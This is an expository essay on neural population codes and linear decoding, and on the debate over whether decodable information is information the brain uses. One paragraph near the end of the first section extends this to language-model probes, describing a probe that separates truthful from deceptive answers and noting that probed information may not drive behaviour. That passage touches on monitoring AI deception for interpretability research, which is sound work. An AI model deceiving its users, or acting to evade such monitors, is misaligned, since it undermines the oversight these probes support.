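# Decodable Versus Used: The Neuroscience Debate over Population Codes and Its Lessons for Language Models

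## Population codes, decoders and what it means to use information

Neural decoding is the prediction of something outside the brain, such as a picture on a screen or a movement of the arm, from recorded brain activity. Engineers use these predictions to steer cursors and robotic arms. Scientists also decode to learn what information a brain area holds, and Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, urge more caution about this second use. A working decoder shows that a researcher with a computer can recover the picture from the activity, but neuroscientists disagree about how far this is evidence that the animal's own brain recovers the picture and uses it.

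### Spikes, tuning and voxels

Neurons signal to one another mostly with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per unit of time. In sensory areas, the rate often depends on some property of the stimulus, and a plot of the average rate against that property is the neuron's tuning curve. In the classic example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed edges to cats and found that many neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, fire most at one orientation and less as the edge turns away from it.

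A single neuron's response can be ambiguous, as Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) point out in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*. A neuron that fires most for a vertical edge will fire equally for an edge tilted 20 degrees to the left and one tilted 20 degrees to the right. The response of a second neuron, tuned to rightward tilts, resolves the ambiguity. A population code is information that many neurons carry jointly and none carries alone. We can picture the activity of forty neurons as a point in a space with forty axes, one for each neuron's firing rate. Because firing varies from trial to trial, repeats of the same stimulus produce a cloud of points. Decoding means distinguishing the clouds produced by different stimuli.

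Counting spikes usually requires putting electrodes into the brain. Heller and David (2022), in *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy*, lowered an array of 64 contacts into the auditory cortex of ferrets and sampled the voltage 30,000 times a second. Software sorted the spikes by the cell they seemed to come from, and the researchers corrected the sorting by hand. They classed a group of spikes as a single neuron only if they estimated the contamination from other cells at 5% or less. They played each of 60 sounds 50 times. Experiments in which the animal performs a task usually allow far fewer repeats, so the shape of each cloud of responses is often poorly known.

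Most work on people uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks a few millimetres across. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* estimates that each can contain a million or so cells. The signal is slow, peaking four to five seconds after the neurons respond, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* reports that the signal mainly reflects the input neurons receive, not the spikes they send. A difference between voxels therefore does not show which neurons differ, or even whether their output differs. Decoding from the pattern across many voxels is called multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA).

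### How a decoder works

The most common decoder is linear. It multiplies each activity in the list r by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its output is the sign of w·r + b, where w is the list of weights and b sets the threshold. A positive result means stimulus B, and a negative one means stimulus A. Geometrically, the decoder places a flat boundary between two clouds of points. This simple rule is appealing partly because a neuron does something similar. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*, describe the boundary as an approximation to a higher-order neuron that forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a threshold. Researchers therefore often call information explicit when a single linear step can extract it.

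A computer finds the weights from training data, trials for which the researcher supplies the right answers. Accuracy on those same trials means little, because with 100 neurons and 50 trials, some set of weights will almost always sort the trials perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin. The researcher therefore keeps some trials out of training and judges the decoder only by its accuracy on this held-out data. That accuracy is compared with chance level, the score available without looking at the brain. Chance level is 50% for two equally common stimuli, but if one stimulus makes up 80% of the trials, a decoder that always gives that answer scores 80%. On 100 held-out trials of two equally common stimuli, a useless decoder will often score 55% by luck.

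The content of the held-out trials also limits the conclusion. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, take the example of a decoder that separates one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. If it succeeds on new recordings of responses to the same two photographs, this shows only that the activity differs between the two images, which is true almost anywhere in the visual system. To show that the area separates cats from dogs, the decoder has to work on photographs of animals that were not in the training set.

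### Why later processing adds nothing about the stimulus

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, whatever the form of the relation between them. The uncertainty about the stimulus before the neural response is known is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), which is one bit for two equally likely stimuli. H(S|R) is the average uncertainty that remains once the response R is known, and the mutual information is I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R). It is zero when the response is independent of the stimulus, and one bit in the two-stimulus case when the response always identifies the stimulus. It doesn't measure whether the brain uses that information. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, add that a decoder's performance gives only a lower bound on mutual information. A decoder may perform at chance even when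 the information is present, because it is too simple or has had too little data.

In vision, all the information about the image enters at the eye. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) gives figures of some 100 million photoreceptors, which detect the light, and about a million retinal ganglion cells, which carry the result to the brain. Everything downstream works from what those cells send. The data processing inequality states that mutual information with the stimulus cannot rise along such a chain. Anything one could learn about the image from a later area, one could also learn from the ganglion cells by running a simulation of that area on their output. Memory and expectation can help with an ambiguous image, but they supply no further facts about the image itself.

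The retina already holds all the information vision can use, yet nobody thinks it recognises faces. Later visual areas change the format of that information. DiCarlo and Cox compare the retinal responses to two faces, each seen in every pose and light, to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets never cross, so the responses contain the information that tells the faces apart, but no flat boundary separates the sheets. On DiCarlo and Cox's account, the later areas gradually untangle the sheets until a flat boundary can separate them.

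Single neurons can carry more information in later visual areas than in earlier ones without violating the data processing inequality. The inequality constrains the whole population, and processing can gather into one neuron information that was spread over many. This accounts for an apparent exception in the rat. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* (Tafazoli et al., 2017) measured the mutual information carried by single neurons and found that information about an object's identity that survives changes in its appearance rises from V1 to later visual areas. The study also used linear decoders to measure how much of the information was easy to read out.

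### Four claims in one word

When a neuroscientist says that an area "represents" the orientation of an edge, they may be making any of four claims. The first is that information about orientation is present, meaning that the mutual information is above zero. The second is that the information is linearly available, so that one weighted sum and one threshold can extract it. The third is that the activity varies with behaviour, differing between trials on which the animal reports "vertical" and trials on which it reports "horizontal". The fourth and strongest is that the brain uses the information, so that its presence affects what the animal does.

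It is easy to construct a population code containing information that a linear decoder can't fully recover. Suppose one neuron fires for bright vertical bars and dark horizontal ones, and another fires for any bright bar. Together they determine the orientation exactly, but a weighted sum with a single threshold can classify at most three of the four kinds of bar correctly. A brain could still use this code by computing the orientation with several layers of neurons. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (2021) examines similar cases, in which irrelevant variation in the stimulus weakens or eliminates each neuron's average tuning and linear readout fails. Readout here means how later parts of the brain take information from a population and act on it.

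Neural activity that varies with behaviour is weaker evidence of use than it seems. Pohl and colleagues imagine an area that contributes to neither perception nor action but receives spillover activity from a neighbour that contributes to both. Recordings from the first area would still predict the stimulus and the animal's choice. "Use implies causality," they write, and correlations alone cannot establish a cause. Recent recordings have found correlates of actions and choices all over the brain, even in early sensory areas, and The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?* treats it as an open question whether all of that activity contributes to the decision.

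*Decoding the Brain*, by Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, describes and then criticises the argument that because a linear decoder works roughly as a neuron does, information that it can extract must be "used (or usable)" by the brain. The brackets obscure the disputed step from usable to used. Information is usable if a neuron with suitable connections and weights could extract it, but it is used only if such a neuron exists and affects behaviour.

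### Two neurons and one animal

A numerical example shows how much the claims can differ. An animal sees stimulus A or B, equally often, and has to report which. Neuron 1 averages 10 spikes for A and 20 for B. Neuron 2 averages 10 for A and 12 for B. For a given stimulus, each neuron's spike count follows a bell curve across trials, with a standard deviation of 4, and is independent of the other neuron's count.

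The usual measure of how well a signal separates two stimuli is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. For neuron 1 it is 10/4 = 2.5, and for neuron 2 it is 2/4 = 0.5. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, give the general rule for combining two signals, and when the noise is independent it reduces to adding the squares:

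d′ = √(2.5² + 0.5²) = √6.5 ≈ 2.55

When the stimuli are equally common, the best possible decoder answers correctly with probability Φ(d′/2), or about 90%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It weights the neurons 5 to 1, in proportion to how much each neuron's average count differs between the stimuli, and answers B when 5r₁ + r₂ exceeds 86.

Suppose the animal's decision depends on neuron 2 alone, and the animal reports B when neuron 2 fires more than 11 spikes. The animal's d′ is then 0.5, and it is right about 60% of the time. The gap between the decoder and the animal is wider in bits, with the decoder's answers carrying about 0.53 bits about the stimulus and the animal's about 0.03. If neuron 1 does not feed into neuron 2, silencing neuron 1 would not change the animal's behavior. The table compares the animal with a decoder that the researcher retrains on whatever activity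 is left.

| | Both neurons active | Neuron 1 silenced | Neuron 2 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best decoder, retrained | 90% | 60% | 89% |
| Animal | 60% | 60% | 50% |

The animal's choices depend on neuron 2, which adds less than a percentage point to the decoder's accuracy. With neuron 2 silent, the count never passes 11, so the animal reports A every time and is right on half the trials. The neuron that adds most to the decoder's accuracy has no effect on the animal's choices.

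Neuron 1's activity nonetheless varies with behaviour. It averages 16 spikes when the animal reports B and 14 when it reports A, because both the neuron and the report depend on the stimulus. Holding the stimulus fixed removes the difference here. For this reason, choice probability measures how well a neuron's activity predicts the animal's choice when the stimulus does not change.

But holding the stimulus fixed is a safeguard only if the neurons' noise is independent. Real neurons often share some of their trial-to-trial variation, which neuroscientists call noise correlation. Suppose the correlation between the two neurons is 0.2, which is at the high end of the values Heller and David report as typical. Neuron 1 then predicts the animal's choices slightly better than chance even with the stimulus fixed, although the animal doesn't use it. The best decoder also changes. It gives neuron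 2, the only neuron the animal uses, a weight of zero, because neuron 2's count adds no information once neuron 1's count is known. The shared noise alone predicts 2 extra spikes from neuron 2 for every 10 extra from neuron 1, which is exactly how the responses to the two stimuli differ. The opposite can also happen. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a voxel that carries no information about the stimulus but gets a large weight because it helps cancel noise in another voxel.

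### Layers, activations and probes

A language model can be decoded in the same way. It is an artificial neural network that predicts text. For each token, which is a word or piece of a word, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them over a series of layers. These activations take the place of firing rates, and a probe is a decoder trained on them. A researcher might record the activations at one layer while the model produces truthful and deceptive answers, fit weights and a threshold that separate the two, and test the result on held-out answers. Across all the tokens together, later layers can't add information about the input text, just as the visual system can't add information about the image. If a probe does better at a later layer, it is because the format of the information has changed. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*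 (2024) treats probes as the counterpart of neuroscience's decoding models and repeats the main criticism of those models, that what they decode may have no causal connection with what the system does.

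## The case for reading representations off linear decoders

Many vision scientists think a linear decoder's success gives evidence about how the brain works, as well as showing that information is present. A single car can produce an endless variety of images as its distance, angle and background change, and Kar and DiCarlo (2023), in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, treat this variety as central to the problem of recognition. If, as DiCarlo and Cox argue, the visual areas handle this variety by changing the format of the retina's output, a decoder restricted to one simple step can show how far that change has progressed.

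### Recognition as a change of format

We can describe a system that recognises objects as applying a very complicated decision rule directly to the retina's output, or as recoding that output in stages and then applying a simple rule. DiCarlo and Cox concede that the difference is largely terminology, but prefer the second description because it fits the anatomy. Signals pass from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last in the chain of areas that primates rely on to recognise objects, and each stage takes about 20 milliseconds. At the end, a single neuron could apply the simple rule.

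The decoder tests format because it is restricted to linear operations. With enough data, a large artificial neural network could probably learn to name objects from recordings of the whole retina, since computer vision systems do much the same with the pixels of a photograph. It would probably succeed with recordings from V1 and IT as well, so its success would not distinguish these areas, because the network would be doing the untangling itself. A linear decoder can't do that. If it can identify objects across changes of view from IT activity but not from V1 activity, then neurons somewhere between the two have done the nonlinear processing.

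Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, require only that biological neurons can perform the single step that makes information explicit, so the step need not be strictly linear. Kriegeskorte and Douglas allow for a neuron that fires most for one pattern of input and less as the input departs from it. But the weighted sum is the usual choice, and Rolls and Treves (2011), in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, argue that the cortical code suits this kind of readout. They review recordings from several primate brain areas and conclude that most of the information is in how many spikes each neuron fires in a short window, with only a little more in the timing of the spikes. As little as 20 milliseconds of activity can be enough to read the information.

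One decoder that Rolls and Treves regard as biologically plausible compares the current response r with the average response r̄(s) to each candidate stimulus s. It multiplies the two neuron by neuron and adds up the results:

score(s) = r · r̄(s) = Σᵢ rᵢ r̄ᵢ(s)

After some scaling, the decoder chooses the stimulus with the highest score. A neuron could compute such a score if its synaptic strengths matched the average response to stimulus s, and competition among neighbouring neurons could select the highest score.

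IT neurons can untangle identity and still respond to other properties, such as pose. DiCarlo and Cox simulated two populations of neurons. In the first, each neuron met the textbook ideal of responding to a face in the same way whatever its position, size or pose. The crumpled sheet of responses to that face therefore shrank to a point, and all information about pose was lost. Neurons in the second population tolerated changes of view only partly. They also separated two faces, but kept each sheet spread out flat, with its poses in order, so a decoder could read identity along one direction and pose along another. The second population therefore supports more tasks, although its individual neurons fall short of the textbook ideal.

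### Object identity in IT cortex

Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, tested how much a linear decoder could read from IT neurons. They recorded from more than 300 sites in two monkeys, one site at a time, while the animals looked at 77 greyscale pictures. The pictures fell into eight groups: toys, foods, human faces, monkey faces, body parts, vehicles, box outlines, and cats and dogs. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze still. The researchers counted spikes between 100 and 300 milliseconds after each picture appeared. They trained a separate linear decoder for each possible answer and took the answer whose decoder gave the strongest output.

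| Task | Chance | 100 sites | 256 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the group (8 options) | 12.5% | 81% | 94% |
| Name the picture (77 options) | 1.3% | 49% | 72% |

With more than 64 sites, more complex decoders did no better than linear ones. This would be expected if earlier stages had already done the nonlinear processing, but a complex decoder can also fail to do better because it has too little training data. A single 12.5-millisecond window, in which a site fired 0.18 spikes on average, was enough to identify the group 70% of the time.

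The result most relevant to untangling comes from a further 71 sites. Hung and colleagues trained decoders on pictures at one size and position, then tested them on pictures half or twice as large, or shifted by two or four degrees of visual angle. Performance fell by less than 10%. They could also read an object's size and position from the same population, at least coarsely, which fits DiCarlo and Cox's account of flattened sheets better than the textbook ideal. DiCarlo and Cox report that the same kind of decoder fails on a V1 population of equal size, but those V1 neurons were simulated, so the contrast with earlier areas is less secure.

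Hung and colleagues present their results as a description of the information available in IT. They note that the brain need not rely on IT alone, or read it the way their decoder does. The monkeys also had no recognition task, so there was no behaviour to compare with the decoder's output.

### New trials, new images and new kinds of image

The 94% figure comes from new presentations of the same 77 pictures, so the objection Kriegeskorte and Douglas raise with their cat and dog photographs applies to it. Adding more photographs does not remove the objection if the test trials repeat the training pictures. A linear decoder has a weight for every neuron or voxel, so it can learn the quirks of many individual pictures without finding anything that cats have in common. Kriegeskorte and Douglas expect such a decoder to succeed even on recordings from the retina. Its success shows only that the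 area carries information about the images.

If a decoder succeeds on new cats and dogs, something in the activity distinguishes the categories. But accuracy of 70% would not show that a flat boundary separates cats from dogs in the full population. The errors might come from noise and from having recorded too few neurons, or the activity patterns for cats and dogs might really overlap. Kriegeskorte and Douglas would claim separability only if accuracy were so high that measurement problems could explain the remaining errors.

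It would still be unclear which features of the animals the neurons respond to. A researcher could train the decoder on ordinary photographs and test it on artificial images that contain only the ears, or only the eyes. If it still worked on the ears, that would be evidence that ear shape contributes to the activity. Similarly, a decoder trained on activity recorded while people look at objects, then tested on activity recorded while they imagine them, can show whether the two kinds of activity share a format.

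By this standard, Hung and colleagues' best evidence about categories comes from a less prominent test, in which they trained decoders on 70% of the pictures and tested them on the other 30%. Accuracy in naming the group was only slightly lower. When they assigned pictures to groups at random, accuracy was much worse, so IT responses to pictures in the same natural group do have something in common. But human faces look alike, as do box outlines, and the neurons may be responding to shared shape instead of category.

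### Matching the pattern of human performance

A decoder's accuracy is a poor guide to which brain area an animal relies on, because accuracy rises with the number of neurons recorded. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, therefore compared which tasks were hard for decoders with which were hard for people. If the brain reads object identity from an area through simple weighted sums, then a decoder that does the same should make more errors on the tasks where people make more errors.

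They generated 5,760 images from computer models of 64 objects, eight each of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. They placed the objects on unrelated backgrounds and varied their position, size and rotation by a small, medium or large amount. The 104 participants saw each image for a tenth of a second and then chose among eight options. Some chose among categories, and others among individual cars or individual faces. This gave 64 tests, such as telling cars from everything else when the view varied a lot. Human d′ ranged from about 5, which corresponds to 99.4% correct on a two-way choice without bias, to about 0.5, or 60%. Categories were easy, individual cars were harder and individual faces were hardest.

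Two monkeys then viewed images from the same set, usually about 50 times per image, while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The researchers trained linear decoders on some images and ran the 64 tests on the rest. They tried 944 combinations of area, time window, decoder type and other choices. For each, they calculated the rank correlation between the decoder's 64 scores and the pooled human scores. For comparison, a typical individual's scores correlated with the pooled scores at 0.93.

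Decoders that read average firing rates from about 100 or more IT sites fell within the range of individual people, while decoders that read V4, simulated V1 neurons or raw pixels fell outside it. The V4 decoder beat people on some tests where the view barely changed and did worse than people where it changed a lot. Recording more V4 neurons would raise its scores on both, so it would not remove the mismatch. V4 neurons also respond to smaller parts of the visual field than IT neurons, which might have put them at a disadvantage when objects moved around. To check this, the researchers used images in which every object stayed in the centre, and the correlation with human scores was 0.87 for IT and −0.20 for V4.

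Majaj and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways of reading IT. They gave the decoder finer spike timing, preserved the variation that neurons share from trial to trial, and used only face-selective sites for face tests. None of these changes improved the match with human performance. The researchers claim only that they found no reason to prefer such codes, not that they ruled them out.

The decoders needed fewer sites to match the pattern of human scores than to match their level. Majaj and colleagues extrapolated that about 529 sites would match both if each site's response were averaged over many repeats. A person sees the image only once, and decoding from single presentations would take an estimated 60 times as many sites. Most sites also combined spikes from several neurons, so using single neurons would double the number. That gives 529 × 60 × 2, or roughly 60,000 neurons, a small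 fraction of the 10 million or so that carry signals out of IT. This is a long extrapolation from 168 sites, and shared noise could change the answer.

This experiment is the most persuasive evidence for the linear view because it tests decoders against behaviour, but it has gaps. It compared decoders reading monkey neurons with human choices. The comparison used average scores for whole tests, so a decoder could match people's scores while making mistakes on different images. Splitting the images at random also put the same 64 objects in both the training and test sets, so the decoder never had to recognise a car it hadn't seen in training. And an area that merely received a copy of IT's activity, like the one in Pohl and colleagues' spillover example, could match human performance without contributing to it. Majaj and colleagues call their readout sufficient to account for performance,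 but showing that recognition depends on IT requires experiments that disrupt it.

### Mixed selectivity

Animals have to respond to the same object differently as the situation changes, which calls for neurons that combine information about both the object and the task. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings made in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and flexible behaviour, while monkeys remembered sequences of objects. Many neurons responded to mixtures of several aspects of the task. These responses look disorderly in individual neurons, but the researchers argue that they make linear readout far more flexible.

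Suppose an animal sees picture A or B under rule 1 or 2, and must decide whether to press a lever. One neuron fires only for picture A, and another fires only under rule 1. If we plot one neuron's activity against the other's, the four situations sit at the corners of a square. If the animal should press only for A under rule 1 and B under rule 2, the two "press" situations are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two. There are 16 ways to assign "press" or "don't press" to the four situations, and a linear readout can produce 14 of them.

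A third neuron that fires only when picture A appears under rule 1 lifts one corner of the square into a third dimension, so a flat boundary can now produce all 16 assignments. The mixture has to be nonlinear, because a neuron that only added the picture and rule signals would do nothing the readout can't do itself. The advantage grows rapidly with the number of variables. With four two-way variables, a linear readout of specialised neurons can produce only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible assignments, while a readout with enough nonlinear mixtures can produce all of them.

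Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) explain this in terms of dimensionality. Highly specialised neurons confine activity to a few dimensions, so a linear readout cannot generate many responses that depend on several variables at once. Mixed neurons spread activity over more dimensions, which allows a linear readout to generate those responses. MIT's *Complex brain function depends on flexibility* describes a computer model by the same group that could learn only a handful of tasks without mixed neurons.

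Mixed selectivity also shows why testing neurons one at a time can miss information. Rigotti and colleagues could still decode each aspect of the task from the population after eliminating individual cells' selectivity for it. A neuron that fires for picture A under rule 1 and picture B under rule 2 has the same average response to both pictures, but anyone who knows the rule can tell from its firing which picture the animal saw.

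If this account is right, the brain has a reason to make information linearly readable. But it also makes any one successful decoder weaker evidence that the brain uses the information decoded. In a population with enough mixed neurons, a researcher could decode all 65,536 assignments, including thousands that the animal has never had reason to use.

### Causal direction and decoder weights

Supporters of linear decoding have acknowledged its limits. A decoder that recovers a picture from visual activity works in the opposite direction to the brain, where the picture causes the activity, which then influences behaviour. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write, "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation," and add that a successful decoder does little to narrow down the possible mechanisms. In 2007, DiCarlo and Cox argued that the visual areas untangle objects but admitted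 that nobody knew how.

A decoder that predicts an animal's choices, including its mistakes, runs in the causal direction, from neural activity to behavior, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas accept that it can serve as a rough model of the brain's readout. The decoders in Majaj and colleagues' experiment fit this description only partly, because the researchers trained them to give the correct answer and compared their performance with people's only afterwards.

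The weights inside a decoder are even easier to misread. It is tempting to assume that a large weight marks a neuron or voxel rich in information. Take two channels:

r₁ = s + n
r₂ = n

In this example, two channels have responses r₁ = s + n and r₂ = n. The signal s is +1 for one stimulus and −1 for the other, and the shared noise n has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Alone, r₁ identifies the stimulus 69% of the time, and r₂ is useless because it contains no signal. But r₁ − r₂ = s, so a decoder that subtracts r₂ from r₁ is always right. Its weights are +1 and −1, so a brain map coloured by the size of the weights would show the two channels as equally important.

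The effect does not depend on perfect cancellation. If r₂ also had independent noise with the same standard deviation, the best decoder would be r₁ − ½r₂, and it would be right 76% of the time. The opposite error is also possible. When two voxels carry the same signal, a fitting method that favours few non-zero weights may arbitrarily keep one and give the other a weight of zero.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas's simplest remedy is to ignore the weights and compare the accuracy of decoders trained on one small region at a time. If r₁ and r₂ came from different regions, this would correctly locate the signal in r₁. But it would not show which channels the animal uses, because the animal's neurons might subtract r₂ just as the decoder does. Silencing r₂ would then impair the animal's choices even though r₂ alone carries no information about the stimulus.

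Showing that the brain uses decodable information therefore requires separate evidence. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen acknowledge that when researchers call a linearly decodable population an explicit representation, they tacitly assume that downstream neurons use the information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas think researchers sometimes make this assumption too easily in sensory systems, where it seems natural. Critics call the underlying inference the decoder's dictum.

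## The case that decoding says little about what the brain represents

*Decoding the Brain*, by Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, introduced the name "decoder's dictum" for the view that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They argue that the dictum is false even on their undemanding definition of representation, which says that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and plays a role in the system because of that information. Successful decoding establishes that the information is there, but they argue that it tells us little about the role.

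### From decodable to represented

Researchers seldom spell out why anyone should believe the dictum, so Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reconstruct the argument for it:

1. If a decoder can tell two experimental conditions apart from neural activity, the activity contains information about the conditions.
2. If the brain represents the conditions in a population code, some procedure must be able to decode them, because other parts of the brain have to.
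3. A representation is a state that carries information about whatever reliably causes it, in a format the rest of the system can use.
4. A linear decoder resembles the brain's own way of reading its signals closely enough to stand in for it.
5. So if a linear decoder can extract the information, this is good evidence that the activity represents it.

Any variable that the brain represents in a population code must be decodable, but this doesn't mean that the brain represents every variable that can be decoded. The argument from decoding to representation therefore depends almost entirely on how closely a linear decoder resembles the brain's readout.

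Neuroscientists already reject the same argument for nonlinear decoders. Kamitani and Tong, who were among the first to decode orientation from fMRI, warned in 2005 that the results of a nonlinear method may reflect the method's flexibility rather than the tuning of neurons. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein call such decoders "informationally greedy" because they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does. Their central claim is that linear decoders are greedy too. Researchers fit a linear decoder's weights to separate the experimental conditions as accurately as possible, and nothing makes those weights resemble a real neuron's connections, even though the neuron may also compute a weighted sum. They also cite a simulation by Davis and colleagues showing that successful decoding with a multivariate method does not guarantee that the signal is multivariate. In the simulation,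 MVPA reliably decoded a signal that varied along only one dimension and that standard analyses of average activity had missed.

*Decoding the Brain* concludes that decoding cannot show that the brain uses the information, or even that it could. The second claim holds better for fMRI than for electrode recordings. Neurons don't take voxels as inputs, so a neuron could not compute a weighted sum of voxels. But a downstream neuron could receive spikes from a hundred IT neurons, so a linear decoder that works on their spike counts shows that the brain could use the information, though not that it does.

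To show that scientists do hold the dictum, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein cite six papers and reviews, published between 2005 and 2014, that state it or strongly imply it. In one of them, Hung and colleagues wrote that their approach could characterise the information "represented" in a cortical area. This is a weak example, since they also warned that the brain might not read inferior temporal cortex as their decoder did. A better example is a review by Kriegeskorte and Kievit, which calls a property explicitly represented if a linear combination of neural activities can read it out. This turns the disputed inference into a definition.

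The criticism does not apply to every use of decoding. Harrison and Tong could decode a remembered stimulus from V1 long after the stimulus had disappeared, and they took this as a sign that the brain recruits V1 to keep it in memory. Their conclusion is about where processing happens, and Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein do not dispute it.

### Orientation and motion in V1

V1 is a good place to test the dictum because electrode recordings have shown what its neurons respond to. Neurons that prefer similar orientations are grouped in columns. In humans the columns are on a scale of about 2 mm, while a typical voxel is more than 2 mm on each side, so each voxel should average over neurons with many different preferences. Yet linear decoders can easily identify the orientation of a grating (a patch of parallel stripes) from V1 voxels, and nobody is sure why.

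*Decoding the Brain* describes three rival explanations. The voxel grid may cut across the columns unevenly, so that one voxel happens to contain slightly more neurons that prefer vertical stripes. V1 may also have a bias on a much larger scale, across its map of the visual field, and respond slightly more strongly to stripes that point towards the centre of gaze. Or the decoder may rely on activity from the border of the patch, where vertical and horizontal stripes meet the background differently. However, Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues reported in 2017 that orientation decoding does not require edge-related activity.

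If the large-scale bias is responsible, a decoder could succeed by comparing a voxel that covers the area just above the centre of gaze, where vertical stripes evoke the stronger response, with one that covers the area to the right of the centre, where horizontal stripes do. Later visual areas would have no reason to make this comparison, because every part of the map has neurons sharply tuned to orientation.

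The dictum is right about V1, which does represent orientation. But researchers already knew this from electrode recordings, and the decoding may have worked because of an accident of the brain's layout. In an area where nobody has recorded from single neurons, researchers would have no way to check whether the dictum was right.

Seymour and colleagues (2009) decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Most neurons in V5/MT+ respond selectively to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion and V1 has no columns for direction. Wang and colleagues later found a bias in how voxels respond to different directions that is present in V1, V2 and V3 but absent from V5/MT+, which would explain the difference in accuracy. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein use this result to argue against restricting the dictum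 to the areas where decoding works best, since that rule would rank V1 above the area best known for processing motion. Seymour and colleagues did not draw that conclusion, because the architecture of the two areas might differ.

The label "motion" may also misdescribe what a decoder has picked up. A fast-moving object can leave a streak in the visual system along its path, like a blur in a photograph. *Direct evidence for encoding of motion streaks in human visual cortex* reports that researchers could decode the orientation of static patterns from V1 and V2, but not from V3 or V5/MT+. A decoder trained on fast motion in V1 might therefore do well partly by reading the orientation of streaks, which would identify the line the object moved along without using any signal for movement.

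### More dimensions than trials

Linear decoders are greedy partly because there is so much room in a space with many dimensions. Thomas Cover worked out how much in 1965. If we plot P trials as points in a space with one axis for each of N voxels, there are 2ᴾ ways to label the trials A or B. Cover's formula gives the number of these labellings that a flat boundary can separate:

C(P, N) = 2 × [ (P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N) ]

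The formula assumes that the points have no special alignment, such as three on one line in a plane. Measurement noise makes such alignments very unlikely. For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. These are the 14 of 16 rules for pressing a lever that a linear readout could produce from one neuron tuned to the picture and another tuned to the rule.

When the number of trials, P, is at most N + 1, the formula gives 2ᴾ, so a boundary exists for every possible labelling. With 100 voxels, a linear decoder can separate every labelling of 101 trials, half of the labellings of 202 trials, and about 0.1% of the labellings of 250 trials. With 300 voxels and 80 trials, a linear decoder can always separate the training data perfectly, however the trials are labelled.

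Held-out trials solve this problem, as long as they are independent of the training trials. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard note in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* that fMRI patterns from neighbouring trials, or from the same scanner run, can be more similar than they should be. A decoder could then succeed on held-out trials by detecting when they took place. Researchers can reduce this risk by training the decoder on some runs and testing it on others.

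A subtler problem remains if the same pictures appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose a researcher tosses the coin once for each picture instead of once for each trial. There are 92,378 ways to divide 20 pictures into two groups of ten, and Cover's result means that with 100 voxels, a flat boundary can separate the pictures' average responses under any of these divisions. If the recordings are clean enough, the decoder will also correctly classify new presentations of the same pictures, however arbitrary the grouping. Testing it on new pictures would show that the grouping was arbitrary, as happened with Hung and colleagues' random groups.

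When categories differ in more than one way, accuracy even on new pictures shows only that the decoder found a reliable difference between them, not which one. For example, if every living thing in an experiment is small and every non-living thing is large, in both the training and test pictures, the decoder could be using size to tell them apart.

### Information that decoders miss

Failure to decode is also hard to interpret. *Decoding the Brain* describes work by Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), who compared fMRI decoding with recordings from single neurons in the face patches of macaques, which are areas with many face-selective neurons. The results from the two methods agreed for viewpoint, which was easy to decode from fMRI, but not for identity. In the patches nearest the front of the brain, single neurons carried strong information about whose face the monkey was seeing, but the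 researchers could not decode it from fMRI.

Gessell and colleagues explain that averaging within voxels can produce this kind of failure. If half of a voxel's neurons fire for one face and the other half for another, its total activity will be the same for both. A change of viewpoint might still be detectable if neurons that prefer the same view are close together. fMRI can sometimes detect identity too. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports that researchers could distinguish two people's faces from activity in a human face area.

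Gessell and colleagues give two other reasons for caution about null results. A different decoder might have succeeded with the same data, and different stimuli might have produced activity that was easier to decode. For example, an area that doesn't seem to distinguish living from nonliving things in photographs might do so in film clips. Researchers have nevertheless used null results to support theories. Failures to decode remembered items are part of the evidence for the activity-silent account of working memory, on which the brain can hold something in mind without sustained firing. Gessell and colleagues think the account may be correct, but that these failures are not enough to establish it.

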